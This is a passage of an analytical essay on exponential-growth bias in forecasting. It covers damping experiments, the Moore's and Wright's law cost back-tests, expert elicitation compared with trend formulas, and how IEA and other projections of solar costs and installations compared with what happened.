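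A pull towards the average slope could explain much of this, but it would not change each group's average forecast slope. The gentle group's average forecast slope was about right, at 2.2. The steep group's was 4.2, below the true average of 4.6, so something else also lowered that group's forecasts overall.

An earlier experiment with curves produced broadly similar results to the straight-line experiment. Harvey and Reimers analysed forecasts from 662 unpaid web visitors, each of whom saw 20 graphs. The visitors exaggerated the curves that were slowing down and damped most of those that were speeding up. More noise strengthened both effects. The straight-line experiment paid participants for accuracy, so the similar results suggest that the incentives didn't make much difference.

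Harvey and Reimers ran a further experiment in which each person saw only one graph, so that other series could not influence the forecasts. They excluded extreme answers, which left 965 of the 1,265 participants. People still damped straight lines and accelerating curves, so damping cannot just be an artefact of showing many series. Damping was also a little stronger for rising straight lines than for falling ones, contrary to earlier research. Forecasts were slightly higher when the graph was labelled as profits than when it was labelled as losses, either because people were optimistic or because they expected the company to do something about its losses.

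The evidence for exaggeration was much weaker here. It appeared for slowing curves after the standard exclusions, but not when all 450 people who saw those curves were included. With an intermediate rule that removed only very extreme answers, it was not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). The only straight lines in this experiment were steep, rising or falling by 6 pixels per period, so the experiment couldn't show whether people exaggerate gentle lines shown on their own. Damping appeared under every exclusion rule.

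### What the three explanations have left

The exaggerated trends are strong evidence against simple anchoring on the last value. Other experiments also cast doubt on anchoring. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 people to test whether estimates stay closer to the anchor when people have less time to adjust, and couldn't confirm it. Their results apply only indirectly here, because their anchors were more or less random numbers, while the last value of a series is useful information. Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, still describe damping as anchoring, with the average of recent values as the starting point.

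Harvey and Reimers favour adaptation, the idea that people learn how far trends usually go. They cite a 1983 study in which Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. The Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, damped the trend much less. This fits the adaptation explanation, although Israelis and Canadians also differ in other ways.

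I find adaptation plausible, but Harvey and Reimers argue for it mainly by ruling out the alternatives. They didn't measure which trends their participants had met in daily life or show that those trends predict how much each person damps. They also allow that people may anchor on their general expectations and adjust towards the new data. People would then still under-adjust, but from those expectations, and this would be a sensible response to noisy evidence.

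People did better with straight lines in a newer study. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend scatterplots by pointing or by giving a number. Participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential curves. This may conflict with the older results less than it seems to. Harvey and Reimers's web visitors did not consistently damp a line with a slope of 6 when it was the middle one of five shapes, but the people who saw the same slope on its own, without feedback, clearly damped it. Whether people damp a straight line seems to depend a lot on the setting, whereas they have underestimated exponential growth in very different settings.

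### Savings and epidemics

Outside forecasting experiments, the most familiar example of this bias involves money. A deposit of 1,000 that earns 7% a year grows to almost 15,000 in 40 years, but to only 3,800 if it earns the first year's interest of 70 every year. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so greatly underestimated their balance at retirement. Economists including Stango and Zinman have studied the bias in household finance, where it can also lead borrowers to underestimate how fast a debt grows.

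The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study how people perceive a real, widely followed exponential process. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study in which participants in March 2020 estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. Because the figures were already public, the study tested what people had noticed rather than how well they could forecast. The result suggests that a forecaster can start with a mistaken picture of the past.

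People also underestimated the growth of the epidemic. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, paid participants according to their accuracy and found that their predictions curved upward less than the actual path. The bias was larger in countries where the epidemic was further along. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants extended 20 charts each, and again they underestimated most when the epidemic was more advanced and the chart used an ordinary linear scale.

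People also misjudged the effect of slowing growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated case numbers under fast and slow growth, and separately estimated how many cases a move from fast to slow growth would avoid. The number avoided should equal the difference between their two case estimates. Among participants who answered the question about avoided cases first, 66% or 76%, depending on the wording, gave a number smaller than that difference. Someone who made the same mistake about a technology would underestimate how much a drop in the growth rate reduces the eventual total, so their forecast could be too high rather than too low.

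### Can people learn to do better?

Changing the question improves forecasts more reliably than asking people to try harder. Breaking the task into yearly steps made no difference in the 1975 experiment, because people applied the same low multiplier at each step. But Timmers and Wagenaar reduced the error considerably by using decreasing series, and when they showed these as numbers, about a quarter of the participants gave statistically correct answers. Logarithmic charts also helped in the pandemic experiment with 122 participants, and some forecasts made from them came close to the target.

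A short lesson can reduce errors on both linear and logarithmic charts, and people with a better mathematical education gain more from it. The coronavirus study with the five-day estimates found that correcting the misperception increased support for social distancing, but greater support does not show that people forecast better. People may learn from a lesson about exponential growth to extend curves upward without learning when growth will stop. An experiment to test this would need to include series that level off and penalise people who fail to predict the levelling off.

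Feedback has had mixed results. The web visitors saw the correct outcomes after each of their 20 graphs, yet on average they still damped the steep curves. They saw each shape only four times, among other shapes, so a forecaster who follows one quantity for twenty years might learn more.

### From volunteers to professional forecasters

Most of these participants were students or web volunteers who spent seconds or minutes on each series. An energy analyst knows which factories are under construction, can run a model, and has colleagues who may object to the result. These differences could reduce the bias, since a spreadsheet, for example, compounds growth correctly. They could also introduce other errors, such as assuming that a subsidy will expire, and experiments with unlabelled curves can't detect those. The flat solar projections came from an organisation with detailed models, so exponential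 growth bias in its staff is at best one possible cause.

The trends in Harvey and Reimers's artificial series always continued, so every damped forecast counted as an error, even if damping would have made forecasts of real sales figures more accurate. Nobody knows the formula for a technology's future cost, so a forecaster has to judge whether the decline will continue, and may have good reasons to expect it to slow. To find out whether experts damp such trends too much, we would have to compare their forecasts with what later happened to many technologies, including those whose costs stopped falling.

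## Expert estimates and simple trend formulas tested on past technology costs

Researchers have tested both expert forecasts and simple trend formulas against past technology costs. Across dozens of products, from transistors to milk, a formula that assumed costs would continue to fall at their past percentage rate kept up with actual costs for about a decade. But for energy technologies in the 2010s, both formulas and experts predicted too little progress in most cases, and the experts did worse.

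### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, *Moore's law* is the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that solar modules, for example, became about 10% cheaper a year between 1980 and 2013. At that rate, a module that costs 100 today would cost 90 next year, 59 in five years and 35 in ten.

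*Wright's law*, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft production, relates cost to experience instead of time. Unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time *cumulative production*, the total made so far, doubles. This percentage is the *learning rate*. If $Z$ is cumulative production, cost is proportional to $Z^{\omega}$, where $\omega$ is negative when costs fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates $\omega$ at −0.38 for solar modules, a learning rate of about 23%. A module that costs 100 now would cost 77 after one doubling, 59 after two and 45 after three, when cumulative production would be eight times its current level.

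Forecasters have to estimate the rate in both laws, and it varies a lot between technologies. Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and electricity from nuclear plants became more expensive.

### A forecast from two data points

Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law into a forecasting method by treating cost as a *random walk with drift*. If $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of cost in year $t$, then

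$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is the difference between a given year's change and the drift. These differences average zero and have a standard deviation of $K$. When changes are small, the values are close to percentage changes, so a drift of −0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year.

A more traditional approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treat each deviation from it as temporary. If a shortage pushes the cost 20% above the line, the forecast is that the cost will return to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast falls at the old rate from the new, higher level. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

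To make a forecast, we average the last $m$ yearly changes and assume that this average change continues. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$, where

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast depends only on the first and last values, because the changes in between add up to the difference between them. If something cost 100 five years ago and costs 60 today, the forecast for five years from now is 60% of 60, or 36. This method extends the past percentage trend without damping it.

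The forecast can go wrong because of surprises in future years or because past surprises distorted the estimated rate:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \text{the sum of the next } \tau \text{ surprises}$$

If surprises are independent, their variances add, so the future ones contribute $K^2\tau$. The estimated rate is an average of $m$ yearly changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. The forecast applies that rate for $\tau$ years, which multiplies the mistake by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future surprises are independent of each other, so the total is

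$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The table shows the typical forecast error for a technology with $K = 0.10$. An entry of 1.37 means that, in a typical miss, the actual cost is either 1.37 times the forecast or the forecast divided by 1.37.

| Years ahead | Typical miss, 5 past changes | Typical miss, 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
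| 10 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.96 |

A longer record of past data greatly improves forecasts 20 years ahead but hardly improves forecasts for next year. When a forecast covers more years than the past data, error in the estimated rate of change adds more to the forecast error than future surprises do.

### What happened in the back-test

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. For each past year, they estimated the rate from the five yearly changes before it and forecast every later year for which they had data. They made 8,212 forecasts this way and mainly used the 6,391 that looked up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by that technology's estimated noise to pool volatile products like memory chips with stable ones like milk.

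The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value. A typical error was therefore about 1.4 times as large as predicted.

The likely reason is that the surprises are not independent. A year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to be followed by another (*positive autocorrelation*). Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a share $\theta$ of each year's new shock over into the next year. Good and bad years then come in runs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out. The runs also distort the estimate of the past rate. With $\theta = 0.63$, the predicted squared errors nearly double and match the actual ones well at almost every lead time. Some of the autocorrelation may be an artifact of the data, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging can create autocorrelation.

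Farmer and Lafond chose $\theta = 0.63$ to fit these same errors, so the predicted error sizes came partly from the test itself, and the match is less impressive than it looks. When they estimated $\theta$ from the individual cost series, they got an average of only 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small at lead times of up to six years. Still, a single value of $\theta$ fits 20 different lead times, which is notable.

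Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast by extending the percentage trend without damping, although few of the series were long enough to test this. Heavy damping would have made the forecasts worse at the shorter lead times by making them lag behind the actual fall in costs.

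But the choice of technologies favours trends that continued. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period. A forecaster halfway through the period could not have known which ones to drop. If the 13 had been included, the formula would probably have overestimated progress more often.

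The sample is also unbalanced, with chemicals and metals making up about three-quarters of the technologies. Much of the chemical data stops around 1972. Longer series allow far more forecasts, so US milk alone, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a third of the 8,212 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much.

They also found that forecasts improved as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as expected if the underlying rates were stable. So for a typical technology in this sample, an apparent speed-up in the last few years was a poor reason to discard older data.

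The technologies that improved fastest also had the noisiest costs, so fast progress did not make costs easier to predict. The logarithm of the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, with yearly noise of 0.83, while for milk both figures were about 0.02.

### A solar forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond then used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, with a drift of −0.10, noise of 0.15 and $\theta = 0.63$. Starting from 82 cents per watt, the central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to 1.18 dollars, and the price has a 5% chance of being higher in 2030 than in 2013. Without autocorrelation, that chance would be about 1%.

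The same method can give the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose solar starts at three times the cost of a rival whose cost is certain to stay the same. At a drift of −0.10, the central forecast for solar reaches the rival's cost after 11 years. But there is a 10% chance that solar is cheaper after five years, and a 28% chance that it is still more expensive after 17. Even with three decades of data on a fairly steady trend, the date when a cost crosses a threshold is very uncertain.

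### Wright's law with the true production figures

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law in the same way on 51 technologies, nearly all from the same set. They gave it a big advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

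The two laws agree because cumulative production usually grows smoothly. Annual output may fluctuate, but it is a small part of the total so far, so the total changes more evenly. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by $r$ a year, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost changes by $\omega r$ a year. If $r$ is constant, this is Moore's law. For solar modules, $r$ was 0.318, so cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. Multiplying $r$ by $\omega = -0.38$ gives −0.121, the same yearly change Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

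Wright's law becomes more useful when someone plans to change the rate of production, such as a government considering a subsidy. This only works if production lowers cost, which the data alone can't establish. Cheaper products also sell better, so lower costs could instead be increasing production. For milk, the estimated $\omega$ of −2.59 would mean that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 83%. But at milk's growth rate a doubling takes about a century, and anything else that improved dairy farming in that time would look like the effect of experience.

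Real forecasters also have to predict production, so any lag in that forecast carries over into the cost forecast. Suppose the world has 2,800 GW of solar power, which we can treat as cumulative production. If it adds 600 GW every year, a learning rate of 23% implies that modules will be about 24% cheaper in five years. If capacity instead keeps growing by 27% a year, as it did in 2025, they will be about 37% cheaper. A good cost formula can therefore produce a cost forecast that is too high just because the forecaster assumed that annual installations would stay flat.

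### Experts and formulas on the same technologies

The usual alternative to these formulas is *expert elicitation*, in which researchers use a structured process to ask specialists for estimates, normally with ranges. Experts can take into account things that past costs don't reflect, such as a new design in a laboratory. But they also read the same reports, and some have a stake in the technology. Experts sometimes expect too much progress. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

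*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of the two approaches. It checked forecasts made from various past years against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. It covered the six technologies that had both expert estimates and cost data. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* (a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service) lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The formulas were four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

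The formulas did better overall. Each method gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, although some of the four formulas did better than others. The formulas' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study.

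For five of the six technologies, both the formulas' and the experts' median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. The formulas' ranges were wider, so they included outcomes that the experts' ranges missed, even when the formulas' median forecasts were also too high.

Six technologies is a small sample. If each median had an independent, even chance of being too high, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. The medians were not independent, because the set includes two kinds of wind power and two kinds of electrolysis, and every forecast was for the same year. Meng and colleagues warn that their results do not show that formulas beat experts in general. The comparison gives good reason to distrust narrow expert ranges, but it is much weaker evidence that forecasts of technology costs are usually too high.

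In 2015, Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, asked wind experts for a central estimate of future costs and a low estimate that they gave actual costs only a 10% chance of falling below. By 2019, the cost of electricity from onshore wind had fallen by 28–36%, more than even the typical low estimate had predicted. Offshore wind costs also fell much faster than the experts had expected.

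Experts may underestimate cost declines because forecasting a steep fall can be embarrassing. Gambhir, who has studied methods of forecasting technology costs, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% drop in ten years, even though solar has already had one. Embarrassment would not explain why a formula made the same error.

### Did the energy sector change?

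Meng and colleagues think the forecasts fell short because of structural change. New policies, along with social and market forces, probably sped up progress across the energy sector, so past rates were no longer a good guide.

Wind power fits this explanation fairly well. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind was 35–46% over about five years, two to four times the long-term figure. A learning rate already accounts for how much the industry has built, so faster construction alone can't explain the change. In many countries, auctions replaced fixed payments and put pressure on prices. Turbines also grew faster than the experts expected, and almost half of the growth they forecast for 2030 had happened by 2019. Cheaper finance and steel explain only a small part of the gap.

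The larger back-test also suggests that extending past trends does not always produce a lag. Its random walk forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, in a sample made up mostly of chemicals and metals.

However, a change in the learning rate is hard to establish from so few years. Together, the 28–36% fall and the estimated learning rates imply that total onshore wind capacity had grown by only about three-quarters of a doubling. A few good years could give the same result without any lasting change.

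We can use Farmer and Lafond's formula to estimate how unusual such a run would be. Their data include about 20 years of Danish wind turbine costs, with a drift of −0.04 and noise of 0.05. With $\theta = 0.63$, the formula gives a chance of about 20% that costs fall by 28% or more in five years, and about 7% that they fall by 36% or more. This estimate is rough because the cost of a turbine is not the same as the cost of the electricity it generates, but it suggests that chance could explain much of the surprise in onshore wind taken alone. Structural change better explains why several energy technologies moved together.

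Solar forecasts may have been too high for another reason. Farmer and Lafond note that module prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s. The random walk treats such a departure as permanent, so if prices later returned to their old path, forecasts made while prices were high would have been too high even though the long-term rate of decline had not changed.

Even if structural change is the right explanation, forecasters may not have been able to correct for it, because they would have had to recognise it while it was happening. Using only the last few years of data would have helped them notice it sooner, but in the larger back-test, shorter histories made forecasts worse on average.

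The wind experts only partly adjusted their forecasts after 2015. In a new survey in 2020, 140 experts started from the new, much lower costs but expected percentage falls about as large as those forecast in the 2015 survey. For onshore wind, their central forecast implied a learning rate of about 13%, close to the long-term figure. This resembles the solar projections on Hoekstra's chart. It would also be the right response if the faster fall in costs were temporary, and Meng and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the faster pace will last.

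### When there is little to extrapolate

Trend formulas need past data, and new technologies have little. *Future Cost and Performance of Water Electrolysis*, a survey of experts on three kinds of electrolysis, gives this as its reason for using expert estimates. A single plant provides no trend, and three or four years of data would give a very uncertain rate of change.

Offshore wind shows that experts can help even when they are wrong about the size of a change. In 2015 there was almost no record of its costs falling, and some studies showed that they had risen since 2000, so extrapolation would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, although they greatly underestimated how fast.

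Onshore wind had a much longer record, but the formulas had no clear advantage there. A forecast based on the historical learning rate would have missed the fall in cost by about as much as the typical expert in the 2015 survey did. The formulas were more accurate overall in Meng and colleagues' comparison, but not for every technology.

### Repairing expert elicitation

Expert forecasts are often overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that actual values too often fall outside the ranges that experts give. They propose a new hybrid form of elicitation. Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten energy technologies, and again the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the formulas'. Wider ranges would help with overconfidence, but they would not keep forecasts from lagging behind actual changes.

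Small changes to the questions may also help. The 2015 wind survey showed respondents a default figure for current costs, which they could change. This may have anchored their answers, so the 2020 survey required respondents to supply their own figure.

Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts about a technology's features instead of its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes their method. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised for each site. The researchers then match these ratings to the learning rates of existing technologies with similar features. For example, a simple, mass-produced product would usually get a higher learning rate than a complex plant designed for one location. Experts can judge such features more reliably than future costs, and the method works for a technology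 that has hardly been built yet.

Sievert and colleagues checked their method against past costs of onshore wind, solar modules and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. The forecast ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. This is encouraging, but wide ranges make high overlap easier, and three technologies are a small test. The researchers also ran the test already knowing that solar modules had become very cheap. A stronger test would record the ratings now for technologies whose costs nobody yet knows.

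Even with a good learning rate, the forecast also depends on whose production lowers a technology's cost, as *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows for electrolysis equipment. Suppose the world's total capacity doubles while the capacity of one new type quadruples, and the learning rate is 20%. If production of any type lowers the cost of all types, one doubling takes the cost of the new type from 100 to 80. If only its own production lowers its cost, two doublings take it to 64. Past data on a young technology may fit both assumptions equally well, so forecasters have to judge which is more realistic.

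Recent work still mostly describes cost forecasts that are too high. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many published projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries, but it relies on earlier studies for this and does not retest it. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) states that most models of energy and the economy have overestimated the costs of renewables and underestimated how quickly people would install them. These two errors can reinforce each other, because a model that projects high prices for solar panels will also project fewer installations, and under Wright's law fewer installations mean a smaller fall in cost.

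## Published energy projections compared with what was built

Many models that governments use for energy planning contain this loop between costs and installations. Their results have been published for decades, so we can compare them with what happened. They projected far too little change for solar power, while cost forecasts for nuclear power erred in the opposite direction by a similar factor.

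### The IEA's solar scenarios

The main scenario on Hoekstra's chart assumes little new policy. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* compares it with the other scenarios in the same editions, which helps show how much of the error came from that assumption. In both the 2017 and 2018 editions, the scenario with the most ambitious policies had about twice the annual installations of the main one in 2040. Since the main scenario stayed near 100 GW in the 2018 edition, the ambitious one reached roughly 200 GW.

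Annual solar installations passed 200 GW in 2022, eighteen years before the ambitious scenario was due to reach that level. According to PV Tech, the trade body SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW of new solar in 2025, after yearly increases of 85%, 32% and 12%. Those figures imply about 243 GW in 2022. Governments had not adopted the policies the scenario assumed, so weak policy assumptions can't explain the whole error.

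Koomey also found an inconsistency in the flat line. If the world starts with 500 GW of solar and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total grows fivefold, or a little over two doublings. At the 20–25% learning rate that Koomey gives for solar panels, they would then cost 40–49% less, yet annual installations in the scenario don't rise. Koomey infers that the model either treats policy as almost the only reason to build solar or limits how much solar a power grid can take. He recalls finding three layers of such limits in a US government model in 1999, which kept wind power out even when he and his colleagues added a high carbon tax. This shows that some modellers do build in such limits, but the model was a different agency's, so it doesn't show that the IEA did.

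Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed the 1993–2022 editions and describe their results in a column for pv magazine. Even the 2022 edition's scenario for reaching global net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 had annual solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The world had nearly reached or already passed that rate by 2025, depending on whose count is used.

The three researchers work at LUT University in Finland, which publishes rival scenarios. Their scenario has 63.4 terawatts (TW) of solar worldwide, about four times the 15.5 TW that the IEA's 2022 scenario reaches in 2050. They attribute much of the difference to gaps in the IEA model, which makes less use of electricity to produce fuels for ships and aircraft and appears to count only large batteries owned by power companies. But neither scenario can be checked against 2050 yet, so this part of their criticism only compares one scenario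 with another. A net-zero scenario is also only one route to a target, and the world can build more solar than that route needs while falling behind on everything else. The comparison with past installations is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the LUT model.

The IEA's projections of total energy demand have been largely accurate, perhaps partly because slow growth is easier to forecast. *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that electricity demand has grown by 3.3% a year since 2019, more than twice as fast as total energy demand. Total demand has therefore grown by less than 1.7% a year, and at that rate a forecast of no change would be at most 8% too low after five years. The same forecast would be 70% too low for installed solar capacity growing at 27% a year, its rate in 2025. Still, the accuracy of the demand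 projections shows that the IEA does not underestimate growth in everything it forecasts.

Solar scenarios are still being revised upward. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, solar produced about 27,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2050. Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* reports that the 2026 edition raises the 2050 figure to almost 32,000 TWh, and that solar produced 2,723 TWh in 2025. Reaching the new figure would take average growth of about 10% a year. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that solar panels produce more electricity than coal plants by 2035 in a scenario where governments carry out the policies they have announced.

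### The cost of solar in 2,905 projections

Way and colleagues checked a much larger set of projections in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. The projections came from *integrated assessment models*, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Researchers use these models to find cheap ways of meeting climate targets. Nine modelling teams had supplied 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

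The gap looks moderate in yearly percentages but becomes very large over a decade.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after ten years, from 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 |
| 6% (faster than every projection) | 54 |
| 10% (rough long-run trend) | 35 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 |

The average projection was nearly four times too high by 2020. The third row extends the earlier trend, in which solar costs had fallen roughly 10% a year for several decades. That would also have been too high, by a factor of about 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, about two-fifths of the models' error came from costs falling faster than this trend. The rest came from projecting much less progress than solar had already been making.

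Like successive editions of one outlook, the 2,905 projections are far from independent, because they came from nine teams, covered one technology and ended in the same year. The teams also started their projections from 2010 but reported them in 2014. Part of the fall in prices had already happened by 2014, so using up-to-date prices would have reduced the error.

Way and colleagues also mention a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 using Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any IEA or integrated assessment projection from that time. This is encouraging for the rule, but a single success picked out afterwards is weaker evidence than a back-test on many technologies.

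### Floor costs and deployment caps

Many of these models already contain Wright's law, so their builders knew that solar gets cheaper as production grows. In the models, building more solar lowers its cost, which makes it worth building still more. Many of the models also assume perfect foresight, meaning that they calculate today's investments using all future costs. Such a model may project solar being built impossibly fast, because this brings the low prices sooner.

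Modellers prevent this with floor costs and deployment caps. A *floor cost* is the lowest cost the model allows, however much the world builds. A *deployment cap* limits how much of a technology can be installed in the model, or how fast installations can grow. The table shows an example technology that costs 100 today and has a learning rate of 20%. It gives the cost after ten years, with and without a floor of 60, for two growth rates of cumulative production.

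| Growth of cumulative production | No floor cost | Floor cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 34 | 60 |
| 15% a year (capped) | 64 | 64 |

With both limits in place, the projected cost is 64. Removing only the floor changes nothing, because growth is too slow for the cost to reach it. Removing only the cap lowers the cost to 60, where the floor stops it. Removing both lowers the cost to 34, but a modeller who tests one assumption at a time could conclude that neither matters much.

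A floor can only raise a projected cost and a cap can only reduce projected installations. Both make forecasts more pessimistic, so errors in many such limits add up instead of cancelling out. The average projection of 77 suggests how restrictive the limits were. At the 23% learning rate for solar modules, costs fall to 77 after one doubling of cumulative production. Solar production had been doubling about every 2.2 years, which would give four or five doublings in the decade. This comparison is rough because a complete system also includes wiring, land and labour, which may get cheaper more slowly than modules.

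Way and colleagues collected floor costs that modellers reported between 1997 and 2020, and found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no empirical evidence for such floors, but they call the floors only a likely cause of the poor projections. That caution is justified because, although the floors were wrong, we would need to rerun the old models without them to learn how much of the error they caused.

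Some limit on growth is still necessary, because it takes time to build factories and grid connections and to train installers, and no technology can exceed total energy demand. Way and colleagues accept that deployment limits probably exist, and their own scenarios slow solar down once it dominates the energy system. They object that modellers set the limits without evidence and so low that growth would reach them almost immediately.

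Newer reviews have found more projections of future solar costs that are higher than costs already reached. *Are we too pessimistic?*, as summarised by pv magazine, compared 40 studies containing 150 scenarios. About half of the projections for the cost of large solar plants in 2050 were above the actual 2023 cost of roughly $500 per kilowatt. Projections this high appear even in studies designed around at least 95% renewable electricity. *Systematic Underestimation*, from the German solar institute ISFH, describes a review of 60 of these studies, about 18% of which assumed that solar would still cost more than €500 per kilowatt in 2050.

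In 2015, the well-regarded US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected that electricity from large solar plants would cost $91 per megawatt-hour in 2050. In 2024, it projected a 2050 cost of $21, which is 77% lower.

Today's low prices exaggerate these errors somewhat. Solar prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since 2023 because factories made too many modules, according to the IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*. The largest manufacturers were selling at a loss, with margins of about −10%. A projection of long-run cost that is too high by today's prices can therefore turn out closer once the surplus disappears. But the surplus explains little of the error in projections for the 2010s, when costs fell by 15% a year.

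### Testing the IEA's defence

The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts, and *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, from its 2025 *Outlook*, explains the purpose of each. The Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and measures already in place and takes a cautious view of how fast new technologies spread. In this scenario, solar additions in the power sector stall at about 540 GW a year until 2035, which the IEA presents as the outcome if grids struggle to absorb solar and wind.

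This fits one cautious scenario, but the lag also appears in the least cautious ones. For their main chart of past solar costs, Way and colleagues used only scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technological progress. Real policies were weaker, which should have made solar more expensive than in those scenarios, but it became much cheaper. So even under favourable assumptions, the models projected too small a fall in cost.

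The IEA's separate *Renewables* reports do contain forecasts, so they allow a more direct test. In 2021 the agency forecast 145 GW of new solar for that year and 162 GW for 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). SolarPower Europe's figures imply that 243 GW was added in 2022, so the forecast for that year was about a third too low. The agency had just raised its renewables forecasts by some 25% from six months earlier, and its five-year forecasts also rose sharply between 2020 and 2022. Since these forecasts lagged too, the fact that the *Outlook* figures are scenarios does not explain their lag.

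Commercial forecasters did only a little better. They sell their forecasts to companies that build factories and solar farms, so they have a strong reason to be accurate.

| Forecaster | Forecast made in | Year forecast | Forecast, GW | Reported, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | 2019 | 2024 | 120–125 | 593 |
| IEA | 2021 | 2022 | 162 | about 243 |
| BloombergNEF | 2021 | 2022 | 163–221 | about 243 |
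| IEA | October 2025 | 2025 | nearly 600 | 605–690 |
| BloombergNEF | 2025 | 2025 | over 700 | 605–690 |

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120–125 GW through 2024. The world installed about 135 GW in 2020, during a pandemic, and nearly five times the forecast in 2024. The forecast was flat like the IEA's scenarios, although Wood Mackenzie has different clients and no duty to model government policy. Even the optimistic end of the research firm BloombergNEF's range for 2022 was too low.

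Forecasts made at short lead times have much smaller errors than those made years ahead. BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts have still averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011, according to pv magazine.

Forecasters whose estimates have been too low for years can overcorrect just as growth slows. BloombergNEF first forecast 700 GW of new solar for 2025 and then raised the figure, but none of the three counts of that year's additions reached 700 GW. Some analysts also thought the world might install 1 TW in 2026, but SolarPower Europe's central estimate for that year is now about 611 GW, 8% less than in 2025.

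### Which gigawatts to count

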